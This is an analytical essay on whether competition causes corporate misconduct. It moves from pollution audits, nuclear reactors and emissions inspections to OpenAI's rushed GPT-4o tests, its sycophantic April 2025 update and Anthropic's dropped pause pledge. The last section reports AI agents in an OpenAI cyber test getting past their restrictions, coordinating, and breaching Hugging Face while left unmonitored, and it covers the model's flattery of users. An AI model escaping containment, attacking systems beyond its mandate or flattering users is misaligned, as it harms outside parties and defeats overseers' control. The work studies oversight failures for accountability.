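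The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). This estimate is much less certain than the one for false readings. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, and the estimate shrinks to 0.14 or 0.11 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. They argue against capping because the plants with those readings had long records of violations.

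Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because a slightly dirty plant had too little to lose from an honest report to justify cleaning up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

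### Four changes at once

The experiment shows that the four changes together reduced false reporting, but not which of them did so. This is called a bundled treatment, and it matters for a structural claim because the parts correspond to different explanations. Random assignment and central payment removed the plant's power over its auditor. The repeat measurements and the bonus made lying riskier or less profitable without changing that relationship. If repeat measurements alone would have been enough, the old system failed mainly for lack of policing, and the auditors' fear of losing clients might have done little harm under a stricter regulator.

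Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each of the four changes separately. Trying every combination would have created 16 groups of about 30 plants each. They also argue that some of the changes would not work alone. An auditor who received a higher fee without any checks could keep the extra money and go on lying. An auditor who faced checks but depended on the plant for next year's work would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

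The researchers do offer some evidence about the separate parts of the new system, though it doesn't come from the lottery. At the start of the second year, when the bonus began, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to its earlier trend. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. But at about that time the auditors also learned how the researchers scored their accuracy, and a firm that sees its score may improve for the sake of its reputation. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system reported more accurately after the engineers checked one of their plants. Those plants still chose and paid their auditors, so the checks seem to have had some effect by themselves.

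Organisations also usually make several changes at once after a scandal. Wells Fargo abolished its sales targets after the head of the division had left and while regulators were watching. A fall in misconduct after combined changes like these shows that the old arrangements were not inevitable, but it can't show which of them caused the misconduct.

### Reactors in a competitive market

Until the late 1990s, American nuclear reactors belonged mostly to utilities whose prices the states regulated. Many states then opened electricity generation to competition, and the utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the transfers, although critics had expected the new owners to neglect it in pursuit of profit.

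She used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the transferred reactors with the change over the same period at the others. If new technology had improved safety everywhere, the method would count only the extra improvement at the transferred reactors. It assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the transfers. Before the transfers, the groups had similar safety records and matching trends. The timing of the transfers also depended largely on state politics, which makes it less likely that the utilities were selling only their safest reactors.

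An earlier version of the study, in Hausman (2013), *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, reports estimates that after the transfers, unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell by 17%, fires by 46%, serious enforcement actions by the federal nuclear regulator by 35%, and workers' total radiation exposure by 25%. The estimates for events are imprecise, but they rule out even a moderate increase. The transferred reactors also produced more electricity, which gave them more opportunities for something to go wrong, so the improvement was larger at a given level of output. A later summary, Hausman (2014), *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, concludes more cautiously that safety did not worsen and may have improved.

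The likely mechanism is that an idle reactor loses a lot of money. A 2011 government report put the running cost of nuclear plants at about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 4.1 cents for plants that burn fossil fuel. The more expensive plants usually set the market price, so an owner forgoes a large profit every hour a reactor is idle. Unlike a regulated utility, a company in a competitive market cannot pass any of this loss on to its customers, so it has a stronger reason to prevent the faults that force a shutdown.

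The transfers also combined two changes, exposing reactors to market prices and giving them new owners, some of which ran several plants. According to a newspaper report that Hausman cites, one of these owners, Entergy, flew a specialist and his equipment between reactors to repair a generator. A company with a single reactor would have had less use for such a specialist, so some of the improvement may have come from sharing expertise across plants.

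The study's more serious weakness is that it cannot measure the risk people fear most, a meltdown. Suppose a reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year, and a transfer doubled it. Fifty reactors running for ten years would have a 90% chance of no meltdown, compared with 95% at the original risk. A decade without one would be almost no evidence that the risk had stayed the same. Shutdowns and fires are a reasonable substitute only if whatever prevents them also prevents meltdowns.

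The owners' incentives give some reason to doubt this. The owner bears the whole cost of an idle reactor, but federal law limits what it must pay for harm to the public. In 2010 each company had to buy $375 million of insurance and, after an accident, contribute up to about $112 million per reactor to a shared pool. The government was responsible for the rest. An owner would still lose its reactor in a meltdown, and an accident at one plant could force others to close. Even so, the study is much stronger evidence that competition encouraged owners to avoid costly interruptions than that it made a catastrophe less likely.

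### When customers punish misconduct

The nuclear results contradict the general claim that market pressure harms safety. They are compatible with the New York results because the two markets reward different behaviour. A driver gains from a false pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no influence over which garages stay in business. A reactor fault costs the owner money within hours. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the unsafe act helps or hurts the people whose money the firm competes for, and how soon, to predict the effect of competition.

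Regulation may also explain part of the difference. The federal regulator can station inspectors permanently at a nuclear plant and order an unsafe one to close. New York's checks on garages are lighter. In 2010 the state revoked 66 inspection licences and suspended 109. Competition might have harmed nuclear safety if the regulator had visited only once a year, but none of these studies tests this.

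More recent work also suggests that the effect depends on the market. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarises a study that concluded competition effectively deters corporate misconduct. Firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterwards, but the effect was statistically significant only for those facing competition. Customers can punish a firm whose conduct they dislike only if they can switch to another, and in New York they used that ability to punish honest inspectors.

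Thanassoulis (2022) reached a related conclusion with a theoretical model of firms facing ethical dilemmas. In the model, a market with many small competitors is not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to a new competitor by specialising, or if the dilemma provokes an emotional response. New York garages seem to meet neither condition, because they all sell the same test at the same price and an inspector who passes a dirty car never meets the people its exhaust harms. The model helps explain why results differ between industries, but it is not evidence that these conditions protect real markets.

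None of the three main studies closely matches the earlier accidents. Boeing resembled the garages in that airlines wanted to avoid simulator training, just as drivers wanted to avoid failing. But airlines do not want their aircraft to crash, and Boeing lost heavily when two did. BP resembled the reactor owners in that a blowout was ruinously expensive, but skipping a test saved it money immediately, while a blowout was only a small possibility. Reactor owners lose money from small faults often enough to learn from them, whereas a drilling team may never see the failure it is risking.

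### From an average to one case

An average effect can give an investigator a prior for a single case. Suppose the investigator selects one false reading from a Gujarat plant under the old system. The new system eliminated about 81% of such readings. If it never turned an honest reading into a false one, there is about an 81% chance that it would have prevented the selected reading. Even before the investigator examines the auditor's files, this exceeds the 66% that the ATSB requires for a contributing factor.

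The 81% starting probability applies to the claim that the whole set of old arrangements produced the false reading. The narrower claim, that this auditor lied to keep this client, must start lower, because the repeat measurements or the bonus alone might have prevented the lie. To support the narrower claim, an investigator would need evidence such as a message from the plant threatening to hire another auditor.

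The prior probability that nearby competition caused a single false pass in New York is much lower. If competition explains between 2% and 8% of false passes there, 5% is a reasonable prior. Suppose the investigator then finds a text message from the garage's owner telling an inspector to go easy on customers because a competitor has opened across the road. If such a message is 20 times as likely when competition caused the false pass as when it did not, the odds formula raises the probability from 5% to 51%. Someone who ignored the study and started at 50% would reach 95%, which is far too high.

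A prior should also reflect what the investigator knows about the firm. The effect of competition was larger at new garages and for older cars, so if a garage that opened last spring falsely passed a 1998 car, the prior probability that competition was the cause should be higher than 5%. For a fire at a transferred reactor, the prior probability that the transfer was the cause should be low, because the average effect of transfers was in the opposite direction. The transfer could still have caused the fire if the new owner cut maintenance, but the maintenance records would have to show those cuts.

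In industries that nobody has studied in this way, an investigator has to borrow a prior from a less similar setting or guess one, and should try several. Raising a claim's probability from 50% to 66% takes evidence about twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while raising it from 10% to 66% takes evidence more than 17 times as likely.

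## Three decisions at AI developers, 2024 to 2026

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count only twelve AI companies that have published a framework for managing catastrophic risks, whereas the economists who studied New York's garages had thousands of firms to compare. Twelve is too few to measure an average effect of competition, so a claim that competition caused a decision at an AI developer has to rest on evidence about that decision.

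Three decisions have left enough public evidence to attempt such a test. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released its GPT-4o model in May 2024, allegedly after cutting safety tests short to get ahead of Google. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. It did so partly because users who tried the update had liked it. In February 2026 its competitor Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe, and cited its competitors as a reason.

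The evidence is mainly news reports, legal complaints and statements the companies chose to publish. The House committee had far more evidence on Boeing, so the conclusions here have to be more tentative.

### GPT-4o and the week of testing

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. That July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had hurried the safety tests. In the version printed by the Sun Journal, three unnamed people said that OpenAI's leaders had chosen a launch date in May, and that safety staff had felt pushed to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks in order to keep to it. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes one source as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

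A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which deals with catastrophic risks, confirmed part of this account. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reports that the team fitted the tests into one week, and that this person called the timing "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". According to The Decoder, the same person said that the team had still carried out the tests. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, admitted to the newspaper that the launch had been stressful but said that the company had tested the model thoroughly, according to Windows Central.

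The claim about Google appeared in a lawsuit the following year. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had spent hours a day talking to ChatGPT, killed himself in April 2025, and his family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), their complaint said that Altman had moved up the deadline to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI had tested for a week instead of months because "they wanted to beat Google Gemini".

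Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reports that the family filed an amended complaint in San Francisco in October 2025. Other plaintiffs were making the same allegation in June 2026. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) both allege that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" because of competition. The complaints contain one side's allegations, not court findings.

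The full claim has three links, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

- Google's plans led Altman to bring the launch forward. The public evidence for this is a straw in the wind.
- The launch date led OpenAI to shorten the tests. The evidence for this is close to a smoking gun.
- Longer tests would have changed what OpenAI released. For the harms described in the lawsuits, the evidence points the other way.

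The best evidence that the tests were shortened comes from the member of the preparedness team. This person was defending the company's work and would have had little reason to concede that the launch date had compressed it unless that were true. The party invitation is weaker evidence. It shows that OpenAI already expected to launch when it had no test results, but a company confident of passing a long and careful test would also have planned a party.

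The launch date suggests that Google influenced OpenAI's timing. Suppose there was a 40% chance that OpenAI would launch the day before Google's conference if it chose the date with Google in mind, and a 5% chance if it did not. The coincidence would then raise the probability that Google influenced the date from 50% to 89%. But OpenAI could have chosen that Monday for publicity from several days on which it was ready to launch, which would have taken almost no time away from testing. The lawsuits depend on Altman having brought the launch forward enough to remove weeks of testing. The coincidence does not help decide between these two possibilities, but the test schedule from before the date was fixed would, and litigation may yet reveal it.

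The newer complaints add little independent support because both quote the unnamed employee from the 2024 news report. The allegation that Altman overruled his safety team could become much stronger evidence if the plaintiffs produce a message in which he did so.

The Decoder suggested another explanation, that OpenAI's management thought the dangers of current models were overblown. If so, staff would still have felt pressured by the launch date, because their managers saw no reason to move it for a test they considered a formality. Both competition and low regard for the tests could have contributed. Checking whether OpenAI gave testers more time when no competing announcement was close to the launch could help separate the two.

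### Whether longer tests would have changed the release

Whether the short tests caused a failure depends on which failure is meant. If the failure is a model that could help someone build a weapon, longer tests would have mattered only if GPT-4o had a dangerous ability that the short ones missed. The news reports say that the process was bad but do not identify such an ability, so the results of the rushed tests may still have been right.

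The lawsuits concern a different kind of harm, in which a chatbot encouraged a vulnerable person to depend on it. The tests that OpenAI compressed into a week were not designed to find this. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a year after the launch, OpenAI wrote that its safety evaluations still concentrated on harm by malicious users. It did test answers to questions about suicide, but it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the process for approving a model. Running the 2024 tests for three more months would probably have told OpenAI a good deal about biological weapons risks but very little about whether vulnerable users would come to depend on the model.

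With more time, someone might have thought of a different test. Suppose there was a 30% chance that a longer schedule would have included tests of long emotional conversations, a 60% chance that those tests would have exposed the problem, and a 50% chance that OpenAI would then have made a lasting fix. The chance of preventing the harm would be 9%. Even if the first figure were 80%, the result would be 24%, far below the 66% that the ATSB requires. These figures are guesses, but the chance of a lasting fix should not be high, because OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. The model that Raine used in his last months was probably not the one that the safety team had hurried to test.

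The family's *First Amended Complaint* contains a more direct explanation. Shortly before the launch, according to TIME, OpenAI changed its written guidance on conversations about self-harm. The new guidance told the model not to "change or quit the conversation", and also not to encourage or enable self-harm. Edelson called these rules contradictory. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT drew Adam away from people close to him "in the pursuit of deeper engagement". If so, OpenAI's instructions mattered more than the length of its tests, and the relevant incentive was to keep users talking, which a company without competitors might also want. OpenAI may also have had a humane motive, since a person in distress may feel rejected if a chatbot ends the conversation. Drafts of the guidance and comments on them would help show which motive OpenAI had.

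### The update that flattered its users

The evidence on the April 2025 update is better, because OpenAI described both the training and the decision. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which AI researchers call sycophancy. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

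OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A much longer account followed on 2 May. In *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) had found the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a computer outage.

OpenAI says the last stage of training its chatbots is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and each has a weight. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

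An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user announces that he is leaving his job to sell an invention that doesn't work. A frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings have a weight of 20% and the main signal has 80%, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If user ratings have a weight of 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer wins whenever user ratings exceed one third of the total weight, even if nobody involved wanted a flattering model. OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

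Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. The company then ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations used to approve models measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

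| Link | Evidence from OpenAI's account | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings became part of the training | A plain description of the new signal | Nearly decisive |
| The ratings made the model more sycophantic | An early assessment that they "likely" amplified the change, along with other causes | Better than a straw in the wind |
| Favourable user tests led OpenAI to overrule its testers' doubts | A description of the choice and an admission that it was wrong | Smoking gun |
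| Revenue or competition led OpenAI to rely on user approval | None | Untested |

OpenAI's admission about the launch is credible because it was embarrassing. The company could have blamed a technical fault and not mentioned the testers. User approval also seems to pass the counterfactual test for the launch. OpenAI says it was choosing between the testers' impressions and the good results, so it would probably have held the update back if the results from users had been poor.

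The user tests were a poor check on this update because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by how many it earned. Wells Fargo's sales figures were misleading in a similar way. If a better model and a merely flattering one each have a 90% chance of a favourable A/B test, the result does not help distinguish them.

The testers' unease was more informative, although it looks more decisive in hindsight than it was. Suppose OpenAI's managers thought there was a 10% chance that the update had a serious fault of this kind. If testers would feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones, their unease should have raised that probability to 25%. That would justify another week of checks, but the managers could still have thought the update was probably fine. OpenAI could replace these guesses by counting how often its testers had felt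 the same way about updates that caused no trouble.

### User approval and revenue

OpenAI does not mention revenue, competitors or a deadline in its account. The account shows that the company gave user approval too much weight, but a commercial incentive is only one possible reason. A charity running a free chatbot would also want to know whether people found it helpful, and might well put a thumbs-up button under each answer. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

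The closest thing to evidence of a commercial motive is that the A/B tests also measured usage patterns. Someone who uses ChatGPT more may be more likely to pay for it. But to show that money influenced the decision, an investigator would need to know whether the product team's targets included growth or time spent in the app, and whether anyone's pay depended on those targets. The Wells Fargo investigators had this kind of information about the bank.

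OpenAI emphasises a rival explanation, a gap in its testing. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company did not require new models to pass an evaluation for it before release. With that requirement, OpenAI might have stopped the update however much users liked it. The gap and the incentive can both be causes, and the incentive may have produced the gap, because a company that profits from agreeable answers has less reason to build a test for excessive agreement. Records of who had asked for the test, and why others had given it a low priority, would help establish whether it did.

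Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed for a user named Allan Brooks, makes a much stronger claim about OpenAI's motives. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic", knowing that some users would suffer. This amoral calculator explanation concerns the product in general, and it fits the April update poorly. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and the company began to withdraw the update four days after it started releasing it. A company that wanted as much flattery as users would accept might have kept the update or weakened it slightly. But the withdrawal is only moderate evidence against the claim, because leaving a widely noticed fault in place would also have been bad for business.

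AI developers can test part of this mechanism in a way that was impossible at NASA or BP. OpenAI could train the same model again without the user ratings and measure how much less it flatters people. The account lists three kinds of change in the update, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Training a model with each combination of the three would take eight runs, and would show whether the ratings increased the flattery alone or only together with another change. Retraining would not explain why OpenAI chose to launch the update.

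### Anthropic's pause commitment

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy specified the protections the company would need at each level of dangerous ability in a model before going further. It "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models advanced faster than the protections, according to text quoted by PC Gamer.

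The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contained this commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and places many of the stricter protections in the second group. It promises to delay a very capable model only in limited circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. According to a summary in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the policy unanimously.

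Anthropic openly cited its competitors. In the policy, it describes a collective action problem, in which companies acting alone cannot achieve what they could achieve together. It says that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

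### What a stated reason proves

Anthropic has stated its motives, while investigators had to infer those of people at Boeing and BP. The people who made the decision know the most about it, and their explanation was uncomfortable for a company with a reputation for caution. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi thought that a newspaper headline blaming competitive pressures "oversimplifies the situation" but "doesn't seem wrong".

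A company also chooses the reasons it gives with an audience in mind. Blaming competitors is embarrassing, but less so than saying that a pause would cost too much, or that the company had promised something it could not do. The bankers Wells Fargo dismissed had a similar motive for blaming sales pressure.

How much a stated reason should count therefore depends on the rival explanation. If Anthropic changed the policy because it believed that pausing unilaterally would not make the world safer, it would be, say, 90% likely to cite its competitors. If it acted to protect its revenue, it might still have cited them 70% of the time, because the argument is respectable and hard to disprove. Against that rival, the statement raises the probability of the first explanation from 50% to only 56%. If Anthropic had instead found the old rules badly written, it would have had less need to mention competitors,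 perhaps doing so 30% of the time, and the statement would raise the probability of the first explanation from 50% to 75%.

Repeating the reason to several journalists adds little, since all the statements accompanied the same announcement. The statements also differ in emphasis. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three causes of what it calls a "structural challenge": its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could easily meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example of the third, it cites a report in which the research institute RAND judged that the highest standard of protection against model theft was "currently not possible".

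An impossible standard would also be a problem for a company without competitors, but that company could have kept the pledge and waited until the standard became possible to meet. Competition therefore passes the counterfactual test, but it doesn't explain the timing, because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. Something must have changed by 2026, such as the strength of the competition, the distance to the next threshold, the prospects for regulation or the company's view of what a pause would achieve.

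The earlier versions of the policy help test the explanation, because Anthropic wrote them before it had a decision to defend. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version already let the company relax its rules in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The argument about competitors was therefore at least sixteen months old when Anthropic dropped the pledge, so the company did not invent it for the announcement.

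The same exception is a problem for the competitive explanation, because if Anthropic could already go ahead whenever a less careful competitor did, competition alone gave it no need to rewrite the policy. As Williams and Freund describe the change, Anthropic used to start from strict protections and could lower them if other developers did not match them. It now starts from a lower level and will add protections if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic can therefore proceed by default and no longer has to justify an exception in public.

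### What a lone pause would achieve

There is a good case that Anthropic had changed its mind about the value of pausing while other companies continued. Its original plan assumed that a model would cross a clear line, that Anthropic would announce this, and that the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. Anthropic says that the evidence has instead been unclear, because its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and it can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

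A pause under these conditions might persuade nobody. Other developers could reply that Anthropic had no proof of danger, and they could hire its staff and sell to its customers. The total risk would fall very little, and might rise if the developers who carried on were less careful. Someone who cared only about safety could accept this argument, which does not involve Anthropic's profits.

The old policy may also have distorted the company's judgement. Announcing that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, which gave it a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Williams and Freund report this as one of the company's justifications for the change. It is a separate structural explanation, because the safety rule itself creates the incentive to understate danger. An investigator could test it by comparing successive drafts of Anthropic's risk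 assessments to see whether the conclusions softened as models approached a threshold.

Anthropic's critics can answer that the safety and commercial arguments support the same action, so a company that stands to gain from the conclusion should not be the only judge of it. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears, in which it stops while careless competitors move ahead, "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the commitment before keeping it had harmed its business. This weakens any claim that an immediate loss of business forced the decision, but is consistent with Anthropic expecting such harm soon.

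The two motives predict different behaviour in some circumstances. A company moved mainly by the collective action problem should keep the protections that work without anyone else's help, press hard for laws that bind its competitors, and slow down when it is safely ahead. A company moved mainly by revenue should do less of each. So far the evidence is mixed. Anthropic has kept its existing protections, which cost it money. Williams and Freund think its efforts to obtain stronger regulation fall short of what its own argument requires, though they recognise that the politics are difficult.

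The pledge may have affected Anthropic's reputation more than it affected events. Williams and Freund believe that dropping it makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, because breaking a public promise would have attracted scrutiny. They are less worried than some other critics, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. If that doubt is right, competition changed what the company promised but perhaps not what it would have done.

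Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and the July 2026 version still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In the February version of the appendix, Anthropic said that if it had clear evidence of a lead in very capable models, it would delay as needed until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. This amounts to a hoop test set in advance. If the company has such a lead and releases the model without making that case, it will be hard to believe that it dropped the pledge because of competitors.

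## The OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's tests harmed another company, whereas nobody has yet shown that Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge harmed anyone. OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of the incident. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its AI models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, each using software tools to work through a long task by itself. Hundreds of agents got past the test's restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

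METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to study the week of 7 to 13 July, found that 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

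No person told the agents to breach Hugging Face, so an inquiry into structural causes has to examine what OpenAI's staff had decided beforehand, such as which tests to monitor and when to stop them.

### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
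| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in a cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | Shut the service down, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it had found |
| 7 July | Nothing new | Restarted its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | Let the tests continue |
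| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert, then evidence linking its agents to the break-in | Stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and announced its involvement |

Besides the decisions on 27 June and 7 July, OpenAI had at some point left these tests without its best monitoring software, which reads an agent's written reasoning and actions and flags anything dangerous. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests.

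OpenAI had switched off some other protections because filters that block dangerous activity would have hidden what the models could do. That was a reasonable way to measure ability, but monitors that only read an agent's reasoning need not lower the agent's score. The purpose of the test therefore explains the missing filters much better than the missing monitors.

### The emails about monitoring

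The structural explanation of the missing monitors depends on three causal claims: competition led OpenAI to set early release dates, executives refused extra monitoring in order to meet those dates, and the extra monitoring would have stopped the breach.

The New York Times published the main evidence on 29 September 2026. Its article, which DT Next also ran as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further protections.

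If the executives wrote what the newspaper reports, their answer is a smoking gun for the second link. Suppose executives had a 30% chance of citing the release date if it was their real reason, and a 5% chance if they just thought the monitoring unnecessary. Their answer would then raise the probability that the date was the real reason from 50% to 86%. But a deadline is also a convenient excuse for ending a discussion with a worried colleague. If the 5% chance were instead 15%, the probability would rise only to 67%.

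Outsiders cannot check the wording because nobody has published the emails. The Times says its reporters viewed messages, but it is unclear from the article whether they saw the executives' answer or employees recalled it afterwards, which would be weaker evidence. The article does not name the executives. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, but either might have had no part in this one.

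OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for raising them and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. He did not deny the exchange in the comments the Times printed. This supports the report only slightly, because companies under investigation seldom discuss internal emails, and Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in August. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which is another reason to want the original emails.

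The evidence for the first link is only a straw in the wind. The article does not say who chose the release dates or why. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, told the newspaper that OpenAI's security was what he would expect from a laboratory that had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". He may be right about the quality of its security, but he was giving an outsider's opinion, not a first-hand account of how the dates were set. Investors and customers might have wanted the models just as early even if OpenAI had had no competitors.

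After the breach, OpenAI delayed a model called Astra, and in September it decided not to release the newer GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns. It still had the same competitors, so competition did not make waiting impossible. But by then the breach had made the danger obvious and regulators were watching, which makes these decisions weak evidence of how executives had weighed competition in the spring.

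### A model with no release date

The identity of the main model is a more serious problem for the explanation. OpenAI says that most of the damage came from a research prototype, which only a small number of its staff used and which the company did not intend to release. Pressure to meet a release date therefore cannot have rushed the prototype's testing.

The explanation could still be correct in two ways. First, the tests also covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, and some of its agents took part in the attack. But monitoring those agents alone would probably not have prevented the breach, because agents running the prototype found most of the ways in. Second, the employees may have asked OpenAI to monitor all its tests. If executives refused in order to protect one model's release, they would have left the prototype's tests unmonitored too. The newspaper reports only that the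 employees were worried about OpenAI's newest models, which fits either possibility.

OpenAI's monitors ran on neither the prototype's tests nor those of the model it was going to sell. This is slight evidence that release dates were not the reason for the missing monitors, because if they were, OpenAI would probably have monitored the prototype more than the other model. A general habit of leaving such tests unmonitored would explain this better, and OpenAI says it had historically concentrated its monitoring on coding work with its most advanced models and paid less attention to research. Staff may have thought that a sealed test with no customers was the safest place to do without a monitor.

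Monitoring also uses computing power, and OpenAI says it now uses much more for this purpose. Records of how the company allocated its computing power in the spring could show whether anyone proposed monitoring these tests, and what they had to give up to do it.

### Whether an alarm would have been enough

The best evidence for the third link is OpenAI's own statement that its current monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This admission is awkward for a company under investigation, but it also promotes the new monitors.

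The estimate may partly reflect hindsight. Before OpenAI searched its old records for similar behaviour, it used what it had learned from the breach to improve its monitors' ability to detect such behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, it will naturally do well on the breach they were based on. A monitor installed in the spring might have raised the alarm later, or not at all. OpenAI could check this by running the spring version on the records from July.

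An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June OpenAI's staff received an alarm, traced it to the agents and let the test continue. Another delay occurred on 20 September, after the company had tightened its security. According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, as summarised by IBTimes UK, the company detected within minutes that an agent had escaped from a training run, but the run continued for two more hours before people intervened.

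A two-hour delay would not have mattered in July if staff had had more than a day's warning. But the people who responded in September already knew about the Hugging Face breach. The decision of 27 June was made before anyone had learned from it, so it is a better guide to what their colleagues would have done two weeks later.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The employees may have asked for a rule like this, only for a monitor, or for something else. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they wanted the kind of monitoring OpenAI later installed, a 90% chance that it would have raised the alarm in time, and a 60% chance that staff would then have stopped the test. On these figures, granting the request would have had a 32% chance of preventing the breach. If the request had included a rule about pausing, the chance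 of staff stopping the test might have been 90%, and the chance of preventing the breach 49%.

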